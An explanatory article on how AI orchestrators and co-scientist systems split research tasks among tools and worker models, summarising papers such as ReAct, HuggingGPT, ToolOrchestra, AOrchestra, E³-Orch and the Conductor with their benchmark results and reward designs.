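# AI orchestrators and co-scientist systems: how models direct tools and other models in research

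## From calling a tool to directing other models

An AI orchestrator is a language model that divides a task into parts, assigns them to tools or other models, and combines the results. A co-scientist system applies this arrangement to research. Under a scientist's direction, its components read literature, propose and rank hypotheses, write code, and plan or analyse experiments. Both depend on the tool call. A language model produces only text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Without help, it is weak at exact arithmetic and has no access to information about events after its training. A tool call fills such gaps by using ordinary software.

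### One tool call, step by step

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes what is now the usual way to give a model tools. Before any work starts, developers put a list of the available tools into the model's prompt. Each entry is written in JSON, a structured text format, and gives the tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and the parameters it accepts. One tool in the paper, get_flight_status, is something the model would call when a user asks about a delayed flight.

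After receiving the question, the model writes some reasoning about what to do next, then a request in the prescribed format that names one tool and gives a value for each parameter. A program outside the model finds the request in this text, runs the tool, and appends the result to the conversation as text. The model then uses the extended conversation to generate the next step, which may be another request or the final answer. The model never executes anything itself, so a developer can use the surrounding program to log, limit or refuse requests.

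An earlier version put the calls inside ordinary sentences. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model to pause mid-sentence when it needed a result. In one example, the model writes that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, then opens a calculator call with 400 / 1400 and stops. The software inserts 0.29, and the model continues with "29%".

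The team had the model, rather than human annotators, insert candidate calls into web text. They then ran the calls and kept those that made the following words easier to predict. Let $L^+$ be the model's prediction error when it has both the call and its result, and $L^-$ the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. A call stayed in the training data only if $L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the team set for each tool. On three sets of fact-completion questions, the trained model beat the best model of its own size without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

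Toolformer could not pass one tool's output to another, however, and it did not account for the computation each call required. In their tests, Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input because the model might otherwise have kept calling tools and never produced an answer.

### The agent loop

A single lookup rarely answers a research question. An agent is a language model that repeats the step above, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. The standard pattern dates from October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined written reasoning with actions. At step $t$ the model has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, and it picks the next action from a distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. *ReAct* added another kind of action, a piece of free text called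 a "thought". A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it.

To answer factual questions, the model could take three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted an answer. To find out which of two magazines is older, for example, the model might write a thought that it needs both founding dates, search for the first magazine, note the year in a second thought, search for the other magazine, compare the years and submit its answer. The model chooses each step as it goes, so if a page lacks the date, its next thought can propose a different search.

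Yao and colleagues tested the loop by prompting PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages to answer, and FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
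| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Reasoning only, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA the loop did slightly worse than reasoning alone. The team labelled 200 attempts by hand, half of them with correct answers, and the failures explain the gap. With access to a source, ReAct had no failures from invented facts or reasoning, which accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone. But it depended on what the source returned, and 23% of its failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions.

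Researchers dispute why ReAct improves performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examines sequential tasks such as the text game AlfWorld and attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task. Changes as small as synonyms in the examples disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to the claim that alternating thoughts with actions makes a model plan better, but a weaker objection to using the loop in engineering. Engineers still use it. For example, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) sets out the same cycle of thought, action and observation for work on industrial 3D printing.

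A loop also needs a way to end. Su and colleagues limited theirs to 50 turns. Yao and colleagues set the limit at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because they found that more steps did not help.

### When the tool is another model

A tool call works the same way whether it goes to a program or to another model. Two of Toolformer's five tools were language models, one for answering questions and one for translation. Su and colleagues go further, listing GPT-5 and models specialised in mathematics and coding in the same catalogue as web search and a code interpreter. To describe each model to the orchestrator, they recorded that model's attempts at ten sample tasks and had another model write the catalogue entry from the record.

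A worker is a model used as a tool, and many papers call it a "sub-agent". It receives its part of the task as text and returns text, and in between it may run its own loop with its own tools. Unlike a calculator, it can give an answer that is fluent and plausible but wrong, which matters a great deal for research.

The first well-known system built around this idea was *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in March 2023 and used ChatGPT to direct specialised models from Hugging Face, a public repository. ChatGPT turned the user's request into a list of tasks, picked a model for each, and wrote the reply once the models had run. Each list entry gave the task's number, its inputs, and the numbers of any tasks whose output it needed. One sample request was for a picture of a girl reading a book, based on the pose in an existing image. Task 0 extracted the pose, and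 task 1 used it to draw the new picture. A placeholder stood in for the pose until task 0 had produced it. Tasks that didn't depend on any others ran at the same time.

### Who sets the order

HuggingGPT is a mixed case. Its program fixes the order of the stages (plan, select, execute, reply), but the model decides which tasks go into the plan. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, calls the two extremes workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines which model or tool runs when, while in an agent the model directs the process itself. A program that always has a model write an outline, checks the outline, and then has a model write the document is a workflow. A system that repairs a fault in a large code base can hardly be a workflow, because nobody knows beforehand which files need changing.

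Anthropic recommends the simplest arrangement that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared model call. Workflows are predictable, while agents suit problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Agents also cost more, and their early errors can compound.

These terms are used inconsistently. The guide classifies "orchestrator-workers" as a workflow, even though the central model in that pattern decides what the subtasks are. Willison, in a commentary also titled *Building effective agents*, notes that some people call any single model with tools an "agent", which he thinks is wrong. A practical test is whether a programmer could have written down the subtasks before seeing the question. If not, a model has to divide the work, and that model is the orchestrator. Most developers prompt a general-purpose model to do this, but Su and colleagues trained a small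 model for it.

### Two reasons to split the work

One reason is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Instructions, tool descriptions, requests and results all have to fit in it. Shen and colleagues could not fit the descriptions of all the relevant Hugging Face models into one prompt, so their program kept only models of the right type, ranked them by number of downloads, and showed ChatGPT the top few.

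Workers ease the limit because each has its own context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that creates workers to search different aspects of a question in parallel. Each worker reads widely and sends back a condensed result. For example, if ten workers each read 100,000 tokens and return 1,000, the orchestrator reads 10,000 tokens instead of a million. However, the orchestrator never sees what the workers leave out. The lead agent also saves its plan to a separate memory at the start, because the system truncates a context that grows past 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.

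The other reason is test-time compute, the computation a system uses while working on a question rather than during training. The majority vote in the table above is a simple example. Without further training, the model rose from 29.4% to 33.4% on HotpotQA when it made 21 attempts and gave the most common answer. Adding workers is another way to use more test-time compute. Workers can explore several lines of inquiry at once and criticise each other's output.

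Anthropic reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The comparison is little evidence for the value of dividing the work, because multi-agent systems also use more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

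Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also found multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks where every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another, as in most coding.

### From chemistry agents to Co-Scientist

Attempts to automate discovery long predate language models. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, goes back to programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables. People wrote all the rules those programs followed. Language models with tools changed this, and chemists were among the first to try them.

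*ChemCrow* (April 2023) gave a language model 18 tools and a ReAct-style loop. The tools ranged from literature search to programs for analysing molecules and reactions, and the system also connected to a robotic synthesis platform. Its developers examined 14 uses, including the synthesis of target molecules, and presented it as an assistant to expert chemists that would also make chemistry more accessible to non-experts. In December 2023, Boiko and colleagues published *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, which describes Coscientist, a GPT-4 system for planning and running chemical experiments.

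Those systems centred on tools. *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs*, from November 2023, describes a team of seven assistants based on GPT-4. Each had its own part of the research process, from literature review and code writing to laboratory operations and data interpretation. People acted as the orchestrator by assigning the tasks.

In Google's Co-Scientist, a software agent called the Supervisor does that job, assigning work to specialised agents that generate, criticise, rank and refine hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). All the agents run on the same model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions, and a persistent memory outside the context window stores the state of the work. The designers did no further training and relied instead on test-time compute, an approach they trace to game-playing programs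 such as AlphaGo, which searched through possible moves before choosing one.

### Co-scientists and AI scientists

Gottweis and colleagues say they do not aim to automate science completely. In their "scientist-in-the-loop" design, a researcher sets the goal and the constraints, can add hypotheses or reviews, and can redirect the system at any time. They contrast this with The AI Scientist, a system by Lu and colleagues whose agents define a problem, survey the literature, design and run experiments, and write up the results. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also use "AI Scientists" in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* for systems that automate research from hypothesis to manuscript. In this usage, a co-scientist works under a scientist's direction, while an AI scientist is meant to run the whole research cycle.

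Authors do not keep strictly to this distinction. *Speak to a Protein* makes the same distinction, describing the fully autonomous AI scientist as a distant challenge and the co-scientist as the collaborative system possible now, but it applies the term "co-scientist" to an interactive tool for analysing proteins, which is far narrower than Google's system. Jedlička groups The AI Scientist, Co-Scientist and a third system, Robin, in a single class of scientific agents and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Boiko's Coscientist, despite its name, is closer to the autonomous end because it controls laboratory hardware directly.

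A system's name is a poor guide to how much of the research it did. It helps more to know who chose the question, who picked the hypotheses worth testing, and who ran the tests. The answers can vary even within one system. Wu and colleagues offer one mode that reproduces a given paper's method, another that looks for gaps in a fixed set of references, and a third that starts from a single question and finds its own literature.

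## How an orchestrator divides a task and hands over the parts

A worker starts with an empty context window, so it has no information about what the user wanted or what other workers have tried unless the orchestrator passes it on. Delegation therefore depends largely on what the orchestrator writes for the worker.

### The four parts of a handover

In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) break a handover to a worker into four parts, $(I, C, T, M)$. The instruction $I$ gives the objective and what counts as success. The context $C$ is a selection of earlier findings that the worker should take into account. $T$ is the set of tools the worker may call, and $M$ is the model that runs it. Their orchestrator, AOrchestra, can only delegate, by filling in these four parts, or finish, by submitting an answer, so it never searches the web or runs code itself. A worker returns a summary of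 its result, any files or references it produced, and any error messages.

Workers interpret instructions differently when the instructions lack detail. Anthropic at first let the lead agent in its research system write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The company concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

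An instruction can also contain too much if some of it is guesswork. In one of AOrchestra's recorded runs, the task was to count the figures with a visible hand in a set of twelve zodiac animals shown at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in 2015. The orchestrator's first instruction included catalogue numbers from memory that belonged to unrelated drawings. Its second instruction ruled those numbers out and suggested others. The fifth worker ran out of time, but it had noted that the snake's long sleeves hide its hands, and the orchestrator passed that on to the sixth. The orchestrator submitted the right answer, eleven, on the tenth attempt, at a total cost of about three dollars.

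Ruan and colleagues tested how much context an orchestrator should pass to its workers, using 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web search, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They kept the workers' model, tools and system prompt the same and changed only the context. The system answered 86% of the questions correctly when workers received the instruction alone, 84% when they inherited everything the orchestrator had seen, and 96% when the orchestrator chose what to pass on. Workers given only the instruction lacked details from earlier steps, while those given everything had to deal with a lot of irrelevant text.

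The result is weaker than it looks. The paper's scores for each difficulty level fit only a split of 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard questions, which gives totals of 84%, 84% and 92%. The best method therefore got four more of the 50 questions right than either of the others, and all three scored the same on the hard questions.

The evidence on tools is more anecdotal. In Anthropic's example, a worker that can only search the web will never find something that exists only in a company's Slack messages. A worker with more tools has to choose among them by their descriptions, and a bad description can mislead it. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. The tool list also determines what the worker is permitted to do.

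A more expensive worker model does not always score higher. With Gemini-3-Flash as both orchestrator and worker, AOrchestra answered 80.0% of GAIA's 165 questions at an average of 79 cents each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the worker cost 91 cents and scored 71.5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 cost 14 cents and scored 67.9%. When the orchestrator could pick a worker from a mixed pool for each subtask, the score was 72.1% at 70 cents, well below always using Gemini-3-Flash. Another model then rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, based on past results and costs, which raised the score to 75.2% and lowered the cost to 57 cents. The orchestrator's ability made a bigger difference. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and kept Gemini-3-Flash as the worker, the score fell from 80.0% to 57.0%.

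### Subtasks as a graph

Some subtasks need the results of others, so the orchestrator has to specify these dependencies, usually as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a subtask, an arrow from one node to another means the second uses the output of the first, and no path leads back to its starting node. In practice, the model writes a task list like HuggingGPT's, with a worker named for each entry, and a program starts each subtask once those it depends on are complete.

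The graph also determines how much time extra workers can save. If subtask $v$ takes time $t_v$, running the whole plan in sequence takes $\sum_v t_v$. With enough workers it takes

$$\max_{P} \sum_{v \in P} t_v,$$

where $P$ ranges over the paths through the graph. The longest chain of dependent subtasks sets the limit, and speeding up anything outside it saves no time. In tests on seven benchmarks by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, their orchestrator ran between 16.7% and 40.4% of its worker calls in parallel. The rest had to run one at a time, even though the planning prompt asked for parallel steps wherever possible.

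Models also write graphs that can't run. In one plan for a mathematics problem, steps 3 and 4 each wait for the other, so neither can start. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained their orchestrator partly with a reward for plans that execute, and 96.3% of its plans then had a valid graph. Without that reward, only 62.1% did, although 85.7% still named only workers that existed. A model can copy a worker's identifier from the prompt, but to avoid a cycle it has to make every entry in the list fit with all the others.

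Some tasks are better left undivided. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator that can answer a simple question itself, without calling any workers. For a harder question, it writes a small dependency graph of subtasks and, in the same pass, assigns each one a model and a type of action, such as reading a document or running code.

Once the workers have finished, E³-Orch uses another model call to merge their outputs into a summary. The summary keeps the relevant findings, leaves out how the workers reached them, and notes what is missing if a step failed. The prompt has no rule for outputs that contradict each other, although such contradictions are common in research. AOrchestra merges after each worker finishes. A reviewing model condenses the record of that worker's actions into a few points on what is done and what remains, and the orchestrator uses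 those points to decide whether to delegate again.

### Planning everything first, or deciding after each result

A graph can cover the whole task or only its next few steps. If the orchestrator writes a complete workflow in advance, a program can run it without calling the orchestrating model again. The workflow may contain branches and loops, so its steps can still depend on earlier results, but only in ways the model specified. At the other extreme, ReAct's agent loop calls the model again after every result.

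*AGENTORCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a direct comparison on the same tasks. It used 650 business procedures that connect services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce through 64 tools. Each procedure came with several sets of inputs and conditions, including errors, for 3,220 variants in all. Half of the accuracy score measured how well a run matched a reference run in its choice of tools, their order, execution and arguments, and the path taken. The other half measured whether the run made the required changes and no others. A run with nothing to score counted as zero.

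| Model | Planned in advance (%) | Step by step (%) | Gap (points) | Advance plans with nothing to score (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 | 40.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 50.1 | 22.0 | 35.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 42.9 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 63.5 | 17.1 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 59.9 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

Every model tested was more accurate when working step by step than when planning in advance. Much of the difference comes from the failures shown in the table's last column. A single malformed argument can stop an advance plan from running. When working step by step, the first three models in the table failed to produce a scoreable run less than 0.2% of the time. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that the gap shrank by about 79% between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the strongest recent model, but GLM-5.2, also recent, has a wider gap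 than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Planning without seeing the inputs does not explain the gap, because six models that saw the actual inputs before planning did no better on average.

Averaged over three models, planning step by step took 23.2 times as many model calls per procedure as planning in advance and generated 3.64 times as many tokens per run. The difference in calls depends on reuse, since each advance plan served about five runs. Someone who asks a research question once would save far fewer calls.

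Changing how the model writes the plan closes part of the gap. When models added one step at a time and a program checked each addition, accuracy rose by an average of 9.98 points across six models, although one of them lost 6.9. In replanning, a program executes the whole workflow, and the model receives the tool calls, results and errors before writing a complete new workflow. Three rounds of this improved all eight models tested, by an average of 6.18 points. The gain was almost the same, 6.13 points, on variants not used for feedback.

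For three of the eight models, none larger than 30 billion parameters, Liu, Huang and colleagues traced 92.6% of that gain to repairing plans that were invalid from the start, typically because an argument had the wrong form or a step referred to a result incorrectly. A program can detect such errors without running the plan. Models that received only these validation errors recovered 75.5% of the gain, ranging from 49.9% to 86.1%. A check that takes little compute therefore provides most of the benefit of a trial run, at least for models of this size.

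The team trained five models on 3,000 separate workflows. Learning to imitate the reference workflows helped all five. Adding reinforcement learning improved only three of them further and slightly lowered the accuracy of the other two. The average gain was 12.18 points, counting the better version of each model. The best of the five still got both the changes and the final output right in only 18.5% of runs.

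Planning in advance did worse even though these were business procedures with workflows already written down, which should have favoured it. Its disadvantage is probably larger for research questions, which usually have no such workflow because what to look for next depends on what the last search found.

### Milestones as a middle course

E³-Orch plans one stage at a time. In round $i$, the orchestrator proposes a milestone $m_i$, a single sentence naming a result that someone could check independently. It then writes a plan $p_i$, a dependency graph for that milestone alone. Workers carry out the plan, in parallel where the graph allows, and a model call merges their outputs into an outcome $o_i$. The orchestrator reads the record so far, $(m_1, p_1, o_1, \ldots, m_i, p_i, o_i)$, and either proposes another milestone or ends the run. This lets the orchestrator change course between milestones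 when a result is surprising, without making a new decision after every tool call.

Liu, Luo and colleagues tested the idea by training a version that treated the whole task as one milestone and so planned everything at once. Average scores were lower than with multiple milestones, falling from 52.3 to 46.3 on mathematics, from 66.5 to 60.7 on simulated household and shopping tasks, and from 14.2 to 10.3 on research questions. This version also used 37%, 85% and 27% more tokens, respectively. Part of the drop in scores may come from the training, because this version had fewer intermediate decisions to compare and learn from. The orchestrator and workers were small, 7-billion-parameter models, and their scores on research questions were low with or without milestones.

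### One question from request to answer

One of E³-Orch's recorded runs shows the whole cycle on a GAIA question. The Metropolitan Museum of Art owns a portrait with the accession number 29.100.5. Several men helped consecrate its subject as a bishop, and the task was to identify which of them never became pope. The orchestrator had two workers, a cheaper one (A) and a stronger one (B).

| Milestone | Subtask | Worker | Waits for |
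|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the sitter | 1. Search the museum's collection | A | – |
| | 2. Extract the title and the sitter's name | A | 1 |
| Find who consecrated him | 1. Search for the record of the consecration | A | – |
| | 2. Extract the names | A | 1 |
| | 3. Check that the record is about the same man | B | 2 |
| Find who never became pope | 1. Check Clement VIII | A | – |
| | 2. Check Camillo Borghese | A | – |
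| | 3. Identify and check the remaining man | B | 1, 2 |
| | 4. Return the answer | A | 3 |

In the first milestone, the system identified the sitter as Cardinal Fernando Niño de Guevara. In the second, it found that Pope Clement VIII had consecrated him, with Camillo Borghese and Alfonso Visconti as co-consecrators. The orchestrator could write the subtasks of the third milestone only after that, because they mention Clement and Borghese by name. A plan written at the start would have needed a general instruction such as "check each man found".

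The second milestone is where a careless handover could do the most damage. A poor instruction might be:

> Look up who consecrated the cardinal in the painting.

A worker that receives only this sentence has no way of telling which cardinal or which painting. Even if the context supplies the name, the worker may stop at the principal consecrator, or return a page of biography from which the orchestrator has to pick out the names. A good instruction covers the points on Anthropic's list:

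> Find the record of Fernando Niño de Guevara's consecration as a bishop. He is the cardinal in the Metropolitan Museum portrait 29.100.5. List the principal consecrator and every co-consecrator by full name, with the page where you found each one. Try reference works on Catholic bishops before general web pages. Do not research what these men did later, because other workers will do that. If sources disagree or you find no record, report that instead of guessing.

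The actual subtasks in the run were much shorter than this. They were enough because the lookup was easy and a separate step checked that the record was about the right man.

In the third milestone, the checks on Clement, who had been pope, and Borghese, who later became Paul V, ran in parallel. The last check had to wait for both because the orchestrator had worded it as a search for the remaining man. A rival system's plan for the same question named all three men and checked them at the same time, but it took eleven steps, compared with nine for E³-Orch, and called the stronger worker seven times, compared with two. E³-Orch's final model call then merged the three milestone summaries into the answer, Alfonso Visconti. That call reads only the summaries, so it would have had no record of Visconti if the second summary had left him out.

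### Anthropic's research system

The research feature that Anthropic described in June 2025 also works in rounds, but without declared milestones or a written graph. The lead agent analyses the question, starts three to five workers at once, and waits for all of them to report before deciding whether to start more or stop. Each worker can call three or more tools in parallel. According to Anthropic, running both workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. When the lead agent has enough material, a separate agent goes through the report and the documents to attach a source to each claim.

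Early versions of the system started as many as 50 workers for a simple question, and the agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with constant updates. The models were poor at judging how much effort a question needed, so the developers wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt. A simple fact gets one worker and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten workers with clearly separate responsibilities. Human testers also found that the agents chose search-optimised content farms over academic PDFs, so the team added guidance on source quality.

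All the performance figures for this system, including the 90.2% gain over a single agent and the fifteenfold token use, come from Anthropic. The company's account omits the two scores behind that gain and the number of questions in the internal test. Its example of a task that only the multi-agent version could complete is naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. That task splits into dozens of independent lookups, which is the best possible case for dividing the work.

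For long outputs, such as code or reports, Anthropic recommends that workers save their results to files and send the lead agent only a reference, so that less is lost as one model after another restates the same material. The lead agent still cannot redirect a worker once it has started, and one slow search delays the whole round. Letting workers return results at different times would remove the wait, but the lead agent would then have to reconcile results that arrive while other work is still under way.

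## How a model is trained to choose which tools and models to call

A general-purpose model that is only prompted to orchestrate may choose badly which models to call. Su and colleagues tested this on 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The orchestrator could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B and a coding model, and the prompt asked for the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, delegated to GPT-5 in 73% of cases when it was the orchestrator, while GPT-5 in the same role chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases.

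Su and colleagues see two biases in these choices, one towards models related to the orchestrator and one towards the strongest model regardless of cost. The evidence for the first bias is weak, because GPT-5-mini is also a sensible choice for a model told to save money. But the choices did hurt performance. GPT-5 scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with web search and a code interpreter, but only 21.2% when it could also call other models. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-5 defaulting to GPT-5-mini.

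Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, saw something similar when they prompted GPT-5 to direct a pool of seven models. Directing the pool, GPT-5 scored 50.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 82.9% on its own. In some runs it gave the final check to a much weaker model, which often broke the required answer format. Removing the four weakest models from the pool raised the score to 67.4%. A prompted orchestrator chooses using only its general knowledge and the prompt, without the feedback that training provides on how well its choices worked.

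### Tasks with checkable answers

In ToolOrchestra, Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as an orchestrator. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training changes only the orchestrator, which can search the web or local documents, run code, and call other models, including GPT-5.

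Each attempt needs a score, so each task needs an outcome that can be checked, which rules out open research questions. Su and colleagues combined an existing set of reasoning questions with 4,063 synthetic tasks from ten domains, including finance, medicine and travel. For each domain, a language model wrote a small database and tools for using it. It then wrote user requests, each with a reference sequence of tool calls, and another model made the requests harder by adding constraints. The team discarded a task if its reference calls produced an error, if models failed all eight attempts at it, or if it required no action.

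An attempt solves a synthetic task if it leaves the database in the same state as the reference calls do, works on the same entries, and mentions the required information. When the answer is a name or a date, GPT-5 judges whether it matches the reference answer.

Each training example offered a random selection of the tools, and prices varied between examples, so the orchestrator couldn't do well by learning to rely on a single tool. Some examples also stated a user's preference. For instance, an employee with confidential files might want to use models on the company's own server.

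### The reward

For each attempt $\tau$, the training program records

$$M^\tau = [m_{t_1}, \ldots, m_{t_n},\ r_{\text{outcome}},\ r_{\text{compute}},\ r_{\text{latency}}],$$

where $m_{t_i}$ is the number of calls to tool $t_i$, $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and the last two entries are the cost in money and in time, both with a minus sign. The program rescales each entry across the attempts at the same task, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. An entry that is the same in every attempt becomes 0. A vector $P$ holds the user's weights, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is

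$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M^\tau_{\text{normalised}} \cdot P & \text{if the attempt solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, low cost 0.5, local search 0.3 and everything else 0. The table shows scores for a cheap solution, an expensive one and a failed attempt, which is included to complete the group. All the figures are invented.

| Attempt | Solved | Cost (cents) | Local searches | Rescaled values (correctness, cost, local search) | Reward |
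|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Yes | 4 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
| Expensive | Yes | 20 | 0 | 1, 0.2, 0 | 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| Failed | No | 24 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 |

The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then calculates an advantage for each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes the orchestrator considerably more likely to produce the text it wrote in the cheap attempt (advantage about 1.12), slightly more likely to produce what it wrote in the expensive one (about 0.18), and less likely to produce what it wrote in the failed one (about −1.30). A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once. Su and colleagues skip groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, because the model learns little from attempts with nearly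 identical rewards.

The formula handles preferences crudely. In the paper's example of the confidential files, local search and two open models have a weight of 1, and everything else, including correctness, has a weight of 0. An attempt must still be correct to get any reward, but the reward then rises with every call to a preferred tool, even if the call isn't needed. Weights can't be negative, so a correct attempt that also sends a confidential file to an outside model isn't directly penalized. Removing outside models from the tool list would be much safer.

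### What the training changed

Su and colleagues compared the trained model, Orchestrator-8B, with prompted models on FRAMES, τ²-Bench and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. FRAMES has 824 questions that each need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the model has to use tools. Cost and time are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

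| Orchestrator | Can call other models | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

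Su and colleagues' orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 35.1% for GPT-5. GPT-5 cost about 3.3 times as much by the averages in the table, while Su and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 for that exam alone. Single models have since scored far higher on the exam. The orchestrator's lead over GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is doubtful, because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7%.

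Most of the small model's improvement came from access to stronger models, not from training. Untrained Qwen3-8B went from 4.7% to 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam once it could call them, and training added another 6.5 points. Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it reduced calls to GPT-5 from 6.0 to 1.6 per task, and the trained model made more use of GPT-5-mini and local search.

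### Writing the instructions too

Nielsen and colleagues, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator called the Conductor. It writes a whole plan of up to five steps as three lists: the model assigned to each step, the instruction for that model, and whether it receives all the earlier outputs or none. For a programming problem, it might assign one model to devise an algorithm and another to write the code using the first model's answer. A version that could choose exactly which earlier outputs each model received did not perform significantly better.

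The reward is 0 if a program can't read the lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The reward doesn't account for cost, but the trained Conductor still used only about three steps on average. Training used 960 problems and two GPUs.

The Conductor's gain over single models depended heavily on how much the workers could reason. The table compares the Conductor with the best single worker on each test, first with workers limited to short outputs and minimal reasoning, then with their full allowance. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and BigCodeBench tests programming with many software libraries.

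| Test | Best worker, limited (%) | Conductor, limited (%) | Best worker, full (%) | Conductor, full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 35.8 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 37.9 |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2025 shrank to less than one of the test's 30 questions when the workers had their full allowance. Much of what the Conductor adds seems to be reasoning that a strong worker can do on its own with that allowance.

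Nielsen and colleagues also tested how much the written instructions matter by retraining the Conductor to give every worker the same one, "Solve the user question". With limited workers, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3% to 58.6%, but scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and general reasoning fell by less than one point. Good instructions help more with programming problems because these have many constraints and format rules. The choice of worker mattered on other tests. With GPT-5 in every role and the full allowance, the Conductor did just as well on AIME but lost about 5 points on GPQA Diamond and 4 on BigCodeBench.

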